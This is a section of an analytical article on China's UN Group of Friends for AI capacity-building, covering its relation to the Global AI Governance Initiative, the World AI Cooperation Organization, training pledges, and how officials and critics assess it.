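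## The Group's place in China's AI diplomacy

The Group is part of a wider Chinese effort to shape how the world governs AI. That effort began publicly with the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Since July 2026 it has also included the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Chinese officials now give more prominence than the Group.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

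President Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme for building infrastructure abroad. Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative* links it to the growing technological rivalry between China and the United States. The timing is consistent with that link, since the United States had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before.

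The Initiative's central claim is that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". In the English version published by China's Ministry of Commerce, China opposes "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It also supports discussions within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI.

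An equal right to develop AI can mean that nobody may stop a country from doing so, or that others should help it. China benefits most from the first meaning because it is the main target of the export controls on chips. A country with unreliable electricity gains little from freedom to develop AI unless it also gets help. The Group deals mostly with such help, which gives poorer countries a practical reason to support an equal right that China also needs for itself.

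China brought the Initiative into the UN in stages. Five days after Xi's speech, China's ambassador sent the text to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, which made it a UN document. Any member state can do this, and it implies no endorsement. The capacity-building resolution carried more weight because the whole General Assembly adopted it, but its call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" is much milder than the Initiative's language about coercive measures.

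At the Group's launch, Fu invoked the Initiative as the basis for the Group's work, according to Lingua Sinica, which cites China's mission. The governments in the room had adopted the resolution by consensus, but they had not adopted the Initiative. Some had supported it elsewhere, and African governments welcomed it at a summit in Beijing in September 2024, according to Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity*, a running list of China's dealings with other countries on AI.

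### Groups of friends as a diplomatic method

China has built groups of friends around Xi's other initiatives too. In September 2021 Xi proposed the Global Development Initiative, which is meant to speed up progress towards the UN's development goals. China launched a group of friends for it the following January, and says that more than 80 countries belong. In September 2025 Xi proposed the Global Governance Initiative, which is about reforming international institutions. The Group of Friends of Global Governance followed on 9 December, with nearly 40 founding members (Zhang, 2025, *The Group of Friends of Global Governance established at the UN*).

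That group is more openly political than the AI group. In a joint statement at the launch, its members reaffirmed sovereignty and non-interference, promised to "amplify our collective voice" and invited like-minded states to join. Cuba's ambassador said the Global Governance Initiative would help countries "defeat unilateral measures". Burundi's ambassador was happy to say that his country had been among the first to join. Kyrgyzstan's ambassador described the group partly as a tool for building capacity in the Global South, which is also the AI group's purpose.

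China can organise a group of friends that takes sides. But it has apparently published neither a member list nor a joint statement for the AI group, and it based the group on a resolution that the United States co-sponsored. China most likely wanted a wide audience more than firm commitments.

The United States had already used the same method for AI, launching a Group of Friends on Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development with Morocco in July 2024, five months before China and Zambia launched theirs. Like the Chinese group, it followed a resolution by the large power that led it and paired that power with an African country. More than 70 member states joined within a few months, according to the Moroccan news site Barlaman Today. In December 2024 Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, told the Security Council that the group was open to every member state and that experts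 from different regions could use it to share good practice.

Governments could take part in both groups, and according to China Daily, the United States attended the launch of the Chinese group. It is unclear how active the American group has been since 2024. Washington has less reason to promote it now, because the new US administration told the General Assembly in March 2025 that it rejected the Sustainable Development Goals.

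| Group of friends | Launched | Started by | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Development Initiative | January 2022 | China | More than 80 countries |
| AI for Sustainable Development | July 2024 | United States and Morocco | Over 70 member states |
| AI capacity-building (the Group) | December 2024 | China and Zambia | No membership figure; more than 80 countries at the launch |
| Global governance | December 2025 | China | Nearly 40 founding members |

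### WAICO and the 5,000 training places

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Most signatories, including Zambia, are Asian or African. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa also signed, but Lingua Sinica notes that no major Western economy did. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which brings the total to at least 34.

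WAICO's aims overlap with the Group's. They include more international cooperation on AI and wider access to AI technology and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states.

The Group and WAICO are very different legally. A group of friends exists for as long as some ambassadors keep meeting, whereas a treaty sets out an organisation's purpose and how it makes decisions, and the governments that ratify it are bound by it under international law. An organisation founded by treaty can usually employ staff, hold money and sign contracts in its own name. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai, and the signatories became its founding members, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), so its membership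 is known, unlike the Group's.

WAICO fits awkwardly with China's call for a central UN role. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The General Assembly will therefore not control its budget or work, whereas in 2023 China supported talks about an AI institution within the UN framework.

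China's deputy foreign minister sees no conflict between WAICO and the UN. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and presented WAICO as a response to calls from the Global South. Many organisations work alongside the UN without weakening it, but WAICO will compete with the UN for the time of small foreign ministries, which can send people to only so many meetings.

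The Group still reaches countries that have not joined WAICO. Of the nine countries that China Daily named at the Group's launch, five signed the WAICO agreement: Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Russia. The other four, the United States, Britain, France and Egypt, are not among the 34 known signatories. Spain and Costa Rica, whose ambassadors spoke at the side event in May 2025, are not among them either. Governments like these can justify attending an informal meeting in New York much more easily than joining a new organisation based in Shanghai.

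At the AI conference that opened in Shanghai the day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over the next five years. In September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning linked the Peking University workshop to this pledge. In the state newspaper Legal Daily's account, she mentioned the Action Plan and WAICO but not the Group.

The pledge is far larger than anything China has done through the Group. The Tsinghua workshop had 37 representatives from 35 developing countries (Zhao, 2025, *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building*). China would need about 135 workshops of that size to fill 5,000 places, or 27 a year. Fu's total of nearly 200 people at three workshops averages about 65 each, which would still mean about 15 workshops a year. China has held four workshops in its numbered series in two years. Unless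 it greatly expands the series, most of the places will have to come from other courses.

### The October 2026 progress report

China had proposed the Group partly to help implement the Action Plan, but it released its progress report on the plan at a forum on global governance in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, in October 2026. *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (Hu, 2026) reports that nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and organisations attended.

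The full text does not appear to be online. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun summarised it on 26 October. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he said access to technology was the starting point, independent development was the goal, and demand should guide what countries supply. Milambo has asked for something similar.

Guo mentioned the Group once, in a list of China's 2024 actions that also included the resolution and the Action Plan. He attributed no results to the Group and did not mention Zambia. He said more about WAICO, and Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) opens with his invitation to join it.

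Other Chinese officials have given speeches that do not mention the Group. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026), the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, listed the resolution, the Action Plan, a programme called AI Plus and WAICO as China's contributions. Amina Mohammed, who had addressed the meeting where Wang proposed the Group, was present. Ma also did not mention the Group in his September 2025 speech at the UN.

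In November 2026 the People's Daily published a commentary by Wan Zhe, a researcher at Beijing Normal University, calling for Global South countries to take common positions at the UN and in WAICO. Wan named several other forums for AI cooperation, but not the Group. The same month Brilliant Habeenzu, the top civil servant in Zambia's science ministry, talked to China's CRI Online about AI cooperation. In the published interview, he pointed out that Zambia was a founding signatory of WAICO but did not mention the Group, which Zambia co-chairs.

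Speakers shorten lists for many reasons, so each omission of the Group is weak evidence. A Xinhua overview from July 2026 does include the Group among China's AI initiatives. Still, WAICO appears in all of these speeches and articles and the Group in only some, which suggests that Beijing regards the Group as a minor part of its AI diplomacy.

### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of experts who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss policy. In a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026, the panel recognised AI's enormous potential benefits and urged countries to improve their AI governance soon, according to Xinhua.

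In May 2026, Fu urged the Group to help advance the panel and the dialogue, but he named no step that it had taken or would take. The Group's most concrete connection to the two bodies is its side event in May 2025. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, who were then leading the negotiations to create both bodies, spoke there to a large audience of fellow diplomats. This may have helped them build support, though Fu did not claim so when he reviewed the Group's work.

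China has mostly used channels other than the Group for its AI diplomacy. At the launch of the dialogue in September 2025, Ma said he looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between the dialogue and WAICO. The General Assembly had scheduled the dialogue's first session for July 2026 in Geneva, but the Group of Friends of Global Governance, rather than the capacity-building Group, held an AI seminar in the city that month.

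### How officials and critics see the Group

Chinese officials describe their AI programmes as "international public goods". In economics, a public good is something everyone can use without leaving less for others. Open AI models come close to this. The health ministry with the X-ray software can download one without asking Beijing, and thousands of others can use the same model. China's vice-minister Chen Jiachang told the Group in May 2026 that Chinese open-source communities had developed more than 170,000 models and supported over 20 million developers (Zhang 2026, *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*). The workshops fit the definition less well because they have few places and China decides whom to invite. The Group's own meetings are open but consist mostly of speeches.

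Milambo and Amandeep Gill, the UN technology envoy, both welcomed the Group when the Tsinghua workshop opened in May 2025. Milambo praised China's "humility and generosity", and Gill called the Group a concrete step towards multilateral cooperation, in Zhao's account. Both had reason to be friendly, since Milambo is co-chair and Gill's job is to encourage governments to work together. They were also speaking before anyone could know whether the workshop had been useful. Milambo was more demanding a year later in New York, when he warned that gaps in computing power, data and financing could widen inequality between countries.

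Ahmed Saleh, an Egyptian foreign ministry official, was more specific in his praise, pointing out at the October 2025 workshop that China had organised three workshops since the Assembly adopted the resolution in July 2024, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). That is quick by UN standards, but the pace of the workshops doesn't measure what participants learned.

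Chinese media also quote favourable comments from outsiders, though these are about China's AI policy in general and not the Group. Xinhua cites an article in the journal Nature which argued that China was leading on global AI governance. Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Hu that Europe could learn from China's focus on practical uses of AI. He added that local people should keep control of their data and share in the value it creates.

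Some evidence supports Lingua Sinica's view that China uses the Group to promote state-centred rules. Ma put "sovereign equality" first among his principles for governing AI, and Guo spoke of respecting each country's "digital sovereignty". The speakers at the May 2026 meeting were officials, diplomats and technical experts, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026).

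But any group of UN member states will consist mainly of officials, and the workshops could help or harm citizens' rights. An official who learns how to regulate AI in public services may use that knowledge to protect people from faulty or intrusive systems, or to monitor people more effectively. The course materials would show which use the workshops encourage, but China has published little about them.

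Lingua Sinica also argues that when the Chinese Communist Party speaks of "friendship", it generally expects the other side to accommodate China's core interests, a term that covers its claim to Taiwan. The Group's name is poor evidence for this, because "group of friends" is a UN expression that the United States also uses.

The participants' conduct only partly fits the argument. Zambia signed the WAICO agreement but attached sovereignty conditions to its AI cooperation with China. Egypt praised the workshops, but it joined Japan's rival group in 2025 and is not among WAICO's known signatories. There is no public sign that the co-chairs have asked anyone for support on Taiwan or a similar issue, but they could do so privately. A government that owes China money may also avoid offending it without being asked.
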